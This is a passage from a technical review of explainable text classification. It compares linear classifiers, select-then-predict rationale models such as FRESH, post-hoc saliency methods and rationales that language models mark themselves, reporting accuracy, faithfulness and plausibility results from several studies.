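Linear classifiers remain competitive on some tasks. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, sorted software bug reports into four levels of severity. Six classifiers with TF-IDF features, some of them linear, had macro F1 scores between 0.430 and 0.489. CodeBERT, a version of BERT for code, reached 0.518, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 reached 0.526. The scores are low partly because the labels are unreliable. Earlier research found that about half of the duplicate bug reports in several projects had conflicting severity levels.

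The TF-IDF scores were also too high because 8% of the test reports were copies of training reports. Removing the copies lowered these scores by up to 0.031 and hardly changed those of the language models, so the real gap is somewhat wider.

In *Baszta* (2026), which deals with harmful content in Polish, a logistic regression had a macro F1 score of 0.868, slightly below the 0.911 of a fine-tuned Polish version of BERT. On texts from a different source, both did much worse, and the gap was again small, with 0.462 for the logistic regression and 0.496 for BERT.

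Comparisons can also favour linear classifiers because of how researchers assign tasks to models. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers averaged 89.9% accuracy over six tasks, and a fine-tuned neural encoder averaged 84.2%. But each task had its own TF-IDF classifier, while a single encoder handled all six, including some it had not been trained on.

With little training data, a linear classifier can be less accurate than a language model. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, trained a logistic regression on only 400 news articles from AG News. It reached 80.0% accuracy, while the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 89.7% without any training examples. In the larger comparison by Cunha and colleagues, linear classifiers trained on around 100,000 AG News articles scored 91.8.

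Butler and colleagues also tried to make a linear classifier more accurate by changing its features. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes/no questions, such as whether a text contains sports terms, and answer them for every text. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each answer, and the language model replaced questions that didn't help. This raised accuracy on online comments with seven emotion labels from 31.3% to 41.0%. The language model alone reached 38.7%. On the news articles, the method reached only 81.3%. Each test used 100 texts and three splits, so small differences may be due to chance. Each answer's contribution to the prediction is exact, but the explanation no longer extends to individual words, because nobody can recompute from the text why the language model answered "yes".

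Training a linear classifier to rely on words that people find convincing may also lower its accuracy, though merely reading its weights does not. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained models to give more weight to passages that people had marked. On hate-speech posts, a logistic regression with compressed TF-IDF features lost 9.35 points of accuracy, while agreement between its explanations and the human marks rose by 6.96 points. DistilBERT lost only 0.80 points of accuracy, but its agreement rose by only 1.11. On film reviews, the logistic regression improved slightly on both measures.

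### FRESH trains the two modules separately

Jain and colleagues designed a select-then-predict model called FRESH, short for "Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding". It avoids joint training as follows:

1. Train a first model to classify full texts.
2. Score every token in each text with any explanation method for that model.
3. Apply a threshold rule to the scores, such as top-k or the best contiguous span.
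4. Train a new predictor on the resulting rationales and the correct labels.

A new text goes through the same selection before it reaches the predictor. The selector can be the first model combined with the scoring method and threshold rule, or a separate network trained to imitate their selections. The separate network did not improve the results by itself, but it allowed the researchers to add human rationales to the training. These rationales helped a little on clinical trials and not at all on reading comprehension.

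The scores don't have to be faithful to the first model. Suppose the first model relies on "superb", but an unreliable scoring method selects "acting" and "plot". This rationale is wrong as an explanation of the first model. But the new predictor receives only those two words, so they are all the evidence it uses. It will probably predict badly, because neither word expresses a judgement. Bad scores in FRESH therefore reduce accuracy, but the rationale remains faithful to the new predictor. The rationale explains only that predictor, so FRESH can't help someone who needs an explanation of the first model.

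Researchers have tested attention and gradients as scores for selecting words, but a linear classifier's contributions would also work. In the review "great acting slow plot moving", a rule that keeps the two words with the highest signed contributions would pass "great" and "moving" to a neural predictor. People could then recompute every selection, and the predictor could still use its knowledge of language.

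But if the rule selects only words that support the linear classifier's label, the selection reveals that label, as in Zheng and colleagues' construction. The predictor could do little more than repeat the linear classifier's decision, including its mistakes. A top-3 rule based on absolute size would also pass on "slow", so the predictor would have more to decide.

### What FRESH and joint training lost

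The next table shows macro F1 scores for FRESH with attention scores and for Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model, both with top-k selection. Brackets show the lowest and highest scores from five random starting points. Jain and colleagues used versions of BERT in every model.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
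| News topics (AG News) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

FRESH lost only 0.01 on full film reviews, which average over 700 words and repeat their opinions. It lost 0.09 on single sentences, where 20% of the text is three or four words. Joint training lost a further 0.07 on the sentences and 0.19 on clinical trials, but nothing on news topics. On reading comprehension, FRESH did better with gradients as importance scores, reaching 0.66.

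Depending on the starting point, joint training on film-review sentences scored anywhere from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.84, better than any run of FRESH with attention. Someone who trains the model many times and uses separate texts to choose the best run may therefore lose much less accuracy than average.

Jain and colleagues concluded that top-k selection did slightly better than contiguous spans. With attention scores, top-k scored higher on news topics (0.91 against 0.88) and film reviews (0.94 against 0.93), lower on clinical trials (0.66 against 0.68) and the same on the other two tasks. With gradients, however, contiguous spans scored higher on four of the five tasks, with the biggest gap on clinical trials (0.67 against 0.62). Selecting contiguous spans, which give readable phrases, therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

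Two of these datasets also appear in the benchmark by Cunha and colleagues. On AG News, their linear SVM scored 91.8 using the full text, about the same as FRESH using 20% of it. On film-review sentences, their logistic regression scored 79.1, close to FRESH's 81 and above the joint model's average of 74. The two teams split the data differently, so small gaps mean little. Still, rationale selection can lose the accuracy gained by replacing a linear classifier with BERT.

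### How well people classify from a rationale

Jain and colleagues also replaced the predictor with people, using 100 texts each from the film reviews and the reading-comprehension task. Three crowd workers saw each rationale, chose a label and rated how easy the text was to read on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy of the majority label and the average rating.

| Rationale | Film reviews, accuracy | Readability | Reading comprehension, accuracy | Readability |
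|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-k | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Joint training, contiguous | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Joint training, top-k | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

People labeled 84% of film reviews correctly after reading a random excerpt with 30% of each review, which helps explain why selection reduces accuracy so little on this task. On reading comprehension, FRESH's best result was only four points above the result for random excerpts, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 texts. People needed the sentences that answer the question, and the selectors often missed them.

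A predictor can even perform better with less text. In *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025), models that classified scientific papers from randomly chosen sentences sometimes outperformed models that received the complete text. Taking a majority vote over several random selections from each paper also worked well. One suggested reason is that some sentences mislead the model. A random selection is a faithful record of what the predictor received, but it gives no reason to prefer those sentences to the rest.

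### How much to blame on joint training

The comparison with FRESH may exaggerate the third loss of accuracy. The jointly trained models tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the models' rationales to a fixed length at test time, which gave the predictors selections of a length they had not trained on. HardKuma, which selects words with a mask that can be exactly 0 or 1, did especially badly. Its top-k F1 score was 0.59 on film-review sentences and ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 on news topics.

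*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) reports much better results for HardKuma with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. HardKuma scored 77.6 on the same film-review sentences, compared with 81.7 for an LSTM that read the full text. But it selected 57% of the words on average, and this share varied widely between runs.

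More recent training methods have recovered some accuracy. Liu and colleagues added an attacker that searches for meaningless tokens on which the predictor relies. The next table shows their results on beer reviews. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary joint training, followed by accuracy with the attacker.

| Aspect | 10% selected | 20% selected | 30% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 79.7 / 82.8 | 86.3 / 87.7 | 84.3 / 85.2 |
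| Smell | 82.9 / 86.3 | 84.5 / 85.4 | 81.8 / 87.3 |
| Feel | 84.7 / 86.6 | 82.6 / 86.6 | 87.1 / 87.1 |

The attacker raised accuracy in eight of the nine settings and made no difference in the other. Selecting more text didn't reliably help. For smell, ordinary training did worse with 30% of the review than with 10%. Each number comes from one random starting point, so some of these differences are probably noise. The experiment didn't include a model that used the full reviews, so it can't show how much selection lowered accuracy.

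On hotel reviews, ordinary joint training reached 96.0% to 97.5% accuracy using about 10% of the text. But for the service aspect, where accuracy was 97.5%, the rationales matched the human-marked passages poorly. Liu and colleagues consider accuracy a poor measure of these models, because a predictor can be accurate even when the selector passes on meaningless tokens. A small loss of accuracy is therefore reassuring only if other tests have ruled out signalling.

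### Accuracy on texts from another domain

All these results come from test texts that resemble the training texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested models on texts from other sources, without retraining them. They used two groups of three datasets. One group contained film-review sentences (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews, and the other contained Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on all three in its group, which gave six tests in the training domain and twelve in other domains.

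The table shows macro F1, averaged over five runs, for the first group. HardKuma used an LSTM and FRESH used BERT, so each appears next to a full-text model of the same type. FRESH selected rationales using importance scores computed by multiplying attention weights by their gradients, a method known as scaled attention.

| Training → test | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
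| SST → SST | 81.7 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB → IMDB | 87.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| IMDB → SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

A very short rationale was often enough when a model was tested on the same domain it was trained on. On IMDB, FRESH lost about three points when its predictor received only 2% of each review, or roughly five words. On the Amazon reviews, HardKuma lost at most 1.6 points in any test, whether in the training domain or outside it, and FRESH lost between 0.7 and 5.5 points.

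HardKuma did not differ significantly from the full-text LSTM in nine of the twelve out-of-domain tests. FRESH, with its two best scoring methods, did not differ significantly in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models often work about as well outside their domain as full-text models. But a difference can fail to reach significance because results vary a lot between runs. HardKuma was 6.2 points behind when trained on SST and tested on IMDB, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, it beat the full-text LSTM, which scored 41.0, worse than guessing.

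When trained on Yelp and tested on SST, FRESH lost 27.5 points, and even HardKuma did better despite its weaker network. One possible reason is that the selections were much shorter than in training. A tenth of an average Yelp review is about 15 words, but a fifth of an SST sentence is only three or four.

HardKuma's selector chose 40% of an IMDB review on average after training on SST, but about 5% after training on Yelp. That 5% was around 11 words, the same number it selected from Yelp reviews. The length of a rationale on a new kind of text may therefore depend more on the training texts than on how much evidence the new text contains.

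### Why faithfulness scores rose outside the domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected post-hoc explanations to become less faithful outside the training domain. They used several methods to score the importance of each word for the full-text BERT model, then computed normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for which higher is better. In many cases, these measures rose outside the training domain. They often rose for random importance scores too.

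The table shows this for the model trained on Yelp. DeepLift is a scoring method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity for an empty input.

| Test texts | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

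DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.23, but its lead over random words was 0.04 on all three datasets. The model had become more sensitive to the removal of words in general, and DeepLift was no better at finding the important ones. Scaled attention's raw sufficiency scores are higher on SST than on IMDB, but its lead over random words is smaller on SST (0.04) than on IMDB (0.16).

Some methods did worse than choosing words at random. When the model trained on reviews of musical instruments classified grocery reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method out of domain only if it beats random words, and trusting it more the larger the margin.

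They also checked whether these faithfulness scores could predict which method would make FRESH most accurate. The choice of method made a large difference on IMDB, where FRESH scored 87.9 with scaled attention but 59.8 with a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. Only four of 36 correlations between the faithfulness scores and FRESH's accuracy were statistically significant, and for the model trained on Yelp and tested on SST the correlation was −0.67. Each correlation covered only a few methods, so the tests could have missed moderate relationships. Finding out how much accuracy a scoring method will lose still requires training a predictor on its rationales and testing it.

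## Linear weights and learned rationales compared directly

Researchers have to compare the selected words to find out which kind of model gives better rationales, because classification accuracy doesn't show this. Lei and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in 2016, when they tested their selector against the weights of a linear SVM on the beer reviews.

### Which words fall in the right sentences

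The SVM had features for single words and for pairs of adjacent words. From each test review, the researchers took words and pairs in descending order of weight until they had about as much text as the selector chose. In an average review of 145 words, that was about 19 words for look and 10 each for smell and feel. The researchers had trained the selector jointly with its predictor, penalizing the length of the selection and breaks between selected words.

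The table shows the percentage of selected words that lay in sentences about the right aspect, according to the human labellers.

| Method | Look (13% selected) | Smell (7% selected) | Feel (7% selected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, tracking earlier choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

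The selector in the last row chose slightly more text for look, at 14%. For smell, about two of the SVM's ten words were in the right place, compared with nine or ten of the selector's. Lei and colleagues give no result for randomly chosen words. If reviewers spend about a fifth of their words on smell, random selection would score about 20%, and the SVM's score would be barely higher.

The SVM scores low partly because a linear classifier gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs. Suppose a review reads "Looks great. The aroma, once it warms, is great." An SVM that predicts the smell rating has one weight for "great", so it can't rank the second occurrence above the first. If the researchers highlight both, half of the highlight is in the wrong sentence. A feature for the pair "smells great" would help in some reviews, but not in this one, because "aroma" and "great" are five words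 apart. A neural selector processes the whole review, so it can learn to skip the "great" that describes the beer's look.

Most of the SVM's disadvantage probably comes from being linear, which keeps it from processing words in context, and a smaller part from having its rationale extracted after the prediction. The attention model processes words in context, but like the SVM, it predicts from the full text, and the researchers extracted its rationale from its attention weights afterwards. Its scores close 73% of the gap between the SVM and the better selector for look and feel, and 91% for smell.

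The remaining gap between attention and the selector may partly reflect scoring that favors phrases, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "a" or "with". Suppose a method's top-ranked word is in the right sentence 60% of the time, but its ten highest-ranked words are there only 35% of the time on average. Extending the top word into a ten-word phrase within the same sentence would raise the score to 60% without making the method any better at identifying relevant text. The SVM and the attention model selected each word or pair separately, whereas both versions of the selector were trained to prefer phrases. A fairer test would also have used the SVM's contributions to select the best contiguous spans.

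Lei and colleagues do not specify whether "highest" refers to the signed weight or its absolute size. With signed weights, the SVM would select praise even in a review that gives a low rating. They also do not specify whether they trained the SVM on the same reviews as the selector, which were chosen to weaken the correlation between ratings for different aspects. If they didn't, words about taste would have been useful for predicting the rating for smell.

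These percentages measure agreement with people about where a review discusses an aspect, not faithfulness. In the example, both occurrences of "great" raised the SVM's score, so highlighting both would be faithful even though one counts as an error. A selector could also choose words from the right sentence and still encode its own prediction in which words it picks.

Lei and colleagues also compared prediction errors, but only for models that read the full reviews. The table gives the mean squared error on ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the typical error (the root mean square) in stars. The RCNN is the type of recurrent network they later used in both the selector and the predictor.

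| Model | Reviews used | Parameters | Mean squared error | Typical error in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 260,000 | 2.5 million | 0.0154 | 0.62 |
| SVM | 1,580,000 | 7.3 million | 0.0100 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 260,000 | 644,000 | 0.0094 | 0.48 |
| RCNN | 260,000 | 323,000 | 0.0087 | 0.47 |

When trained on six times as many reviews, the SVM had an error within 0.03 stars of the best network's. The joint model's error was close to that of the full-text RCNN even when the joint model selected few words. On this task, the models differed much more in which words they highlighted than in how well they predicted.

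### How many important words two models share

Lai and colleagues compared the important words of five models without using human annotations. They used restaurant reviews from Yelp, single sentences from film reviews, and 1,200 hotel reviews, where the task was to tell genuine reviews from ones that crowd workers had made up. XGBoost combines many decision trees. L1 and L2 are the two penalties an SVM can place on large weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

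| Model | Yelp | Film-review sentences | Fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, L2 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| SVM, L1 | 91.5 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| XGBoost | 88.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 95.5 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

BERT scored 3.2 points higher than the L2 SVM on Yelp and 11.4 points higher on the film-review sentences. On the hotel reviews it scored 4.6 points higher, a difference of about 11 of the 240 test reviews.

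For each Yelp review, Lai and colleagues listed every model's ten most important words. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both. The two SVMs used different penalties, which can move weight between correlated words, but their average overlap was still 0.76, or eight or nine shared words out of ten. The L2 SVM's overlap was 0.38 with XGBoost, 0.26 with the LSTM, and 0.18, or about three shared words, with BERT.

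The low overlap between the SVM's and BERT's lists reflects both a difference between the models and a difference in how their words were scored. The SVM's list came from its weights, while BERT's came from attention in its final layer, which may not reflect how BERT reached its prediction. The overlap therefore doesn't show that BERT relied on seven words the SVM ignored. The two neural networks also shared few words, with an overlap of 0.21.

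When Lai and colleagues applied LIME to both the SVM and the LSTM, the two models' word lists overlapped more than when they used the SVM's weights and the LSTM's attention. This held on all three tasks, however many words they listed. They suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's predictions, not on how it works. But greater overlap isn't evidence of greater faithfulness. LIME fits a small linear model in both cases, so some of the agreement may come from LIME itself.

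On the fake hotel reviews, the SVM and the LSTM shared fewer important words when they predicted the same label than when they disagreed, with every scoring method. Lai and colleagues had expected models to share more words when they agreed. Two classifiers can predict the same label from different words, so a linear classifier's contributions can't be used to explain a neural network's prediction, even when the two agree.

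Overlap was generally lower for longer texts, which have more words to choose from. None of the five models had a separate selector, and the study didn't score faithfulness or plausibility. Two lists with no words in common can both be faithful, because each describes a different model.

### Deletion tests and human judgement

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) tested whether scores from deleting words can replace human judgement by evaluating several explanation methods with both deletion scores and a crowdsourcing experiment. The two sets of results correlated only moderately, and other factors also affected people's judgements.

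The crowd workers had to infer the model's prediction from its explanation, not judge whether the explanation was convincing or matched the passages people would mark. A method that always showed the three most positive words for a positive prediction would make this task easy, even if the model had relied on other words. Jain and colleagues gave people the similar task of classifying texts from rationales alone, but did not include words chosen by a linear classifier's weights.

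In her Utrecht University thesis, *Machine-annotated rationales*, Herrewijnen (2020) proposed four approaches to finding faithful rationales and tested them for faithfulness, overlap with human rationales and, in a user evaluation, usefulness to readers. She found faithful rationales for the models she investigated, but also a trade-off between faithfulness and how easily end users could interpret the rationales.

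Such a trade-off is plausible because the words that most affect a prediction may not form a readable phrase. Favouring phrases also slightly reduced comprehensiveness in Brinner and Zarrieß's mask search.

Herrewijnen and three colleagues then designed a neural network that finds its rationale while making the prediction (*Machine-annotated Rationales*, 2021). It keeps the parts of the text that score above a threshold and needs no human rationales for training. They report that its explanations are faithful and similar to people's. This doesn't contradict the trade-off in the thesis, because a rationale can overlap with the text people mark and still be hard for users to interpret.

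Hand-written rules, like linear classifiers, make decisions that people can trace in full. Reichel (2022), in *Explainability in hate speech detection*, compared such rules with three deep-learning models on posts that might be offensive to women or to gay people. The rules had better precision and faithfulness, while the deep-learning models had better F1 scores. Since F1 combines precision with recall, the rules must have missed more of the offensive posts. Their advantage in faithfulness is unsurprising, because a rule that matches a particular insult can be explained by the exact word that triggered it.

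### A lawyer's verdict on human-rights cases

High faithfulness scores don't guarantee that experts will find a rationale convincing. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested this on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal texts, to predict whether the court had found a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. Its F1 score was 0.77.

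They first had to build a new dataset because many labels in earlier ones were wrong. In the training split of a 2019 dataset, only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled "no violation" belonged in that class. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it had never decided whether there was a violation. A lawyer could hardly accept a model's reasons for "no violation" if the model had learned from these labels.

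Namazov and colleagues concentrated on two post-hoc methods: Brinner and Zarrieß's mask search, and Chrysostomou and Aletras's method of choosing the scoring method and rationale length separately for each text. They changed the second method to select several spans per case, each at least five tokens long. The table compares both with simpler methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are normalised so that higher is better. The last two columns show the classifier's F1 score when it received only the rationale and when it received everything else.

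| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Per-text choice | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mask search | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The mask search had by far the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as expected, because it optimises for almost the same properties. Attention was no better than random words on comprehensiveness and hardly better on sufficiency, yet the classifier came close to its full-text F1 score when it received only the words that attention selected. Sufficiency depends on the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, while F1 depends only on whether the label is correct, so a rationale can reduce confidence without changing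 many labels.

The methods also selected different amounts of text, which can affect all these scores. To control for this, Namazov and colleagues ran ROAR, which deletes the same share of tokens for every method and retrains the classifier. Attention did best in this test, and the per-text method did better than the mask search.

For the human evaluation, one legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five concerning the right to a fair trial and five concerning the right to private and family life. The expert knew the outcome and marked the passages that supported it. A second expert, who was unfamiliar with the cases, saw only the rationales from the first expert and the two methods. This expert judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that conclusion.

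The rationales from the per-text method failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and those from the mask search did so in seven. Many were broken fragments, such as "stated that, based". In a case about a flat in Moscow, the per-text method repeatedly selected a paragraph number and the start of a date. The first expert instead marked whole paragraphs or long passages describing the events in order. These selections totalled 3,959 tokens over the ten cases, fewer than the 5,183 selected by the mask search, and the second expert found them far more sufficient.

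The verdict shows that the rationales were implausible to a lawyer, but not that they were unfaithful. LEGAL-BERT may have learned to use paragraph numbers or other features with no legal meaning, in which case the fragments would be a useful warning about the classifier. The methods may also have picked fragments that mattered little to its predictions. The second expert could not tell these possibilities apart, and the faithfulness scores are too inconsistent to distinguish them.

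Only one person judged the rationales, and all ten cases were violations. Namazov and colleagues say the expert study cost thousands of euros, which limited its size. They also tried to replace the second expert with three older open language models. Llama 3.1 had the best agreement, with a kappa of 0.40, but with only 30 sets of rationales the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71.

The study didn't include a linear classifier or a jointly trained selector. A linear classifier's top words, such as "eviction" or "annulment", would be easier to understand than half a date, but they would probably still fail the sufficiency test because they don't tell a lawyer what happened. A selector restricted to whole sentences or paragraphs would at least avoid the broken fragments. For lawyers, the size of the selected pieces may matter as much as whether they are selected before or after the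 model makes its prediction.

### Passages that language models mark themselves

A language model can also classify a text and then mark the words that support its answer. Unlike a learned selector, which selects words before the text is classified, the language model reads the whole text and answers before it marks anything. The marked words are therefore a post-hoc explanation, even though they come from the same model as the answer.

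Brandl and Eberle, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, studied such explanations from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). The models classified film-review sentences, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. The table gives the range of results across the models and, for the news articles, also across four signs of forced labour. Agreement is Cohen's kappa between the model's marks and human marks, calculated only on texts or statements that the model classified correctly.

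| Task | Average length in tokens | Classification, macro F1 | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, English | 21 | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour in news articles | 945 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.12–0.24 |

Plausibility depended heavily on the task and was highest for short sentences with obvious opinion words. It was low for climate claims partly because human annotators disagreed with each other on the same statements, with an average pairwise kappa of only 0.36.

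Brandl and Eberle then compared the marked words with two post-hoc methods that use gradients or similar calculations to score every token. They masked words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. It fell most steeply when they masked the words that the language models had marked themselves, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text.

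However, the comparison gave the marked words an advantage. A model either marks a word or doesn't, so its marks have no ranking. Brandl and Eberle ranked the marked words by how much masking each one lowered the probability, then masked the most influential first. They did the same for the human marks, but kept the post-hoc words in the order of their original scores. When they masked the models' marked words in random order, the probability fell less sharply. The result shows that the marked passages contain influential words, but not that the language models identified those words better than the post-hoc scores did. To show that, the researchers would have to reorder the highest-scoring post-hoc words in the same way.

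The two kinds of explanation also selected different tokens. In the news articles, words such as "the" and "of" made up 35% to 38% of the models' most influential marked tokens and 34% to 39% of the human ones, but only 12% to 25% of the top post-hoc tokens. The post-hoc methods often chose names, dates and news agencies such as Reuters. They also gave high scores to formatting tokens, including the marker that opens the input.

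Brandl and Eberle point out that language models need these formatting tokens for their internal processing, so the scores may be faithful even though they give readers no information about forced labour. In a linear classifier, a token that occurs once in every text would add the same amount to every score, so it would act as part of the constant, and most people would leave it out of the rationale. Leaving formatting tokens out of the post-hoc rankings would make the comparison with marked passages fairer, since the language models could only select words from the text itself.

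### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a linear classifier with a select-then-predict model on the same texts, at the same rationale length, with separate scores for faithfulness and plausibility. Lei and colleagues compared the two on the same texts and at the same rationale length, but measured only whether the selected words came from the right sentences. The two most recent comparisons include scores for both faithfulness and plausibility, but no linear classifier or trained selector.

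The film reviews with exhaustive human marks would suit such a study. Researchers could train four systems on them: a linear classifier explained by its top words, the same classifier explained by its best contiguous spans, a neural network with post-hoc scores, and a neural select-then-predict model. If every rationale contained the same share of the text, comparing the first two would show how much phrases add to plausibility. Comparing the linear spans with post-hoc spans of the same length from the neural network would show the effect of reading words in context. The select-then-predict model would show whether choosing the words before predicting adds anything more.

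To compare faithfulness, the researchers would test each system as a whole and correct for the range of scores it can reach. With 0/1 features, the linear classifier's top words by signed contribution are certain to get the best scores possible for any set of that many words, so only the selector's performance is unknown.
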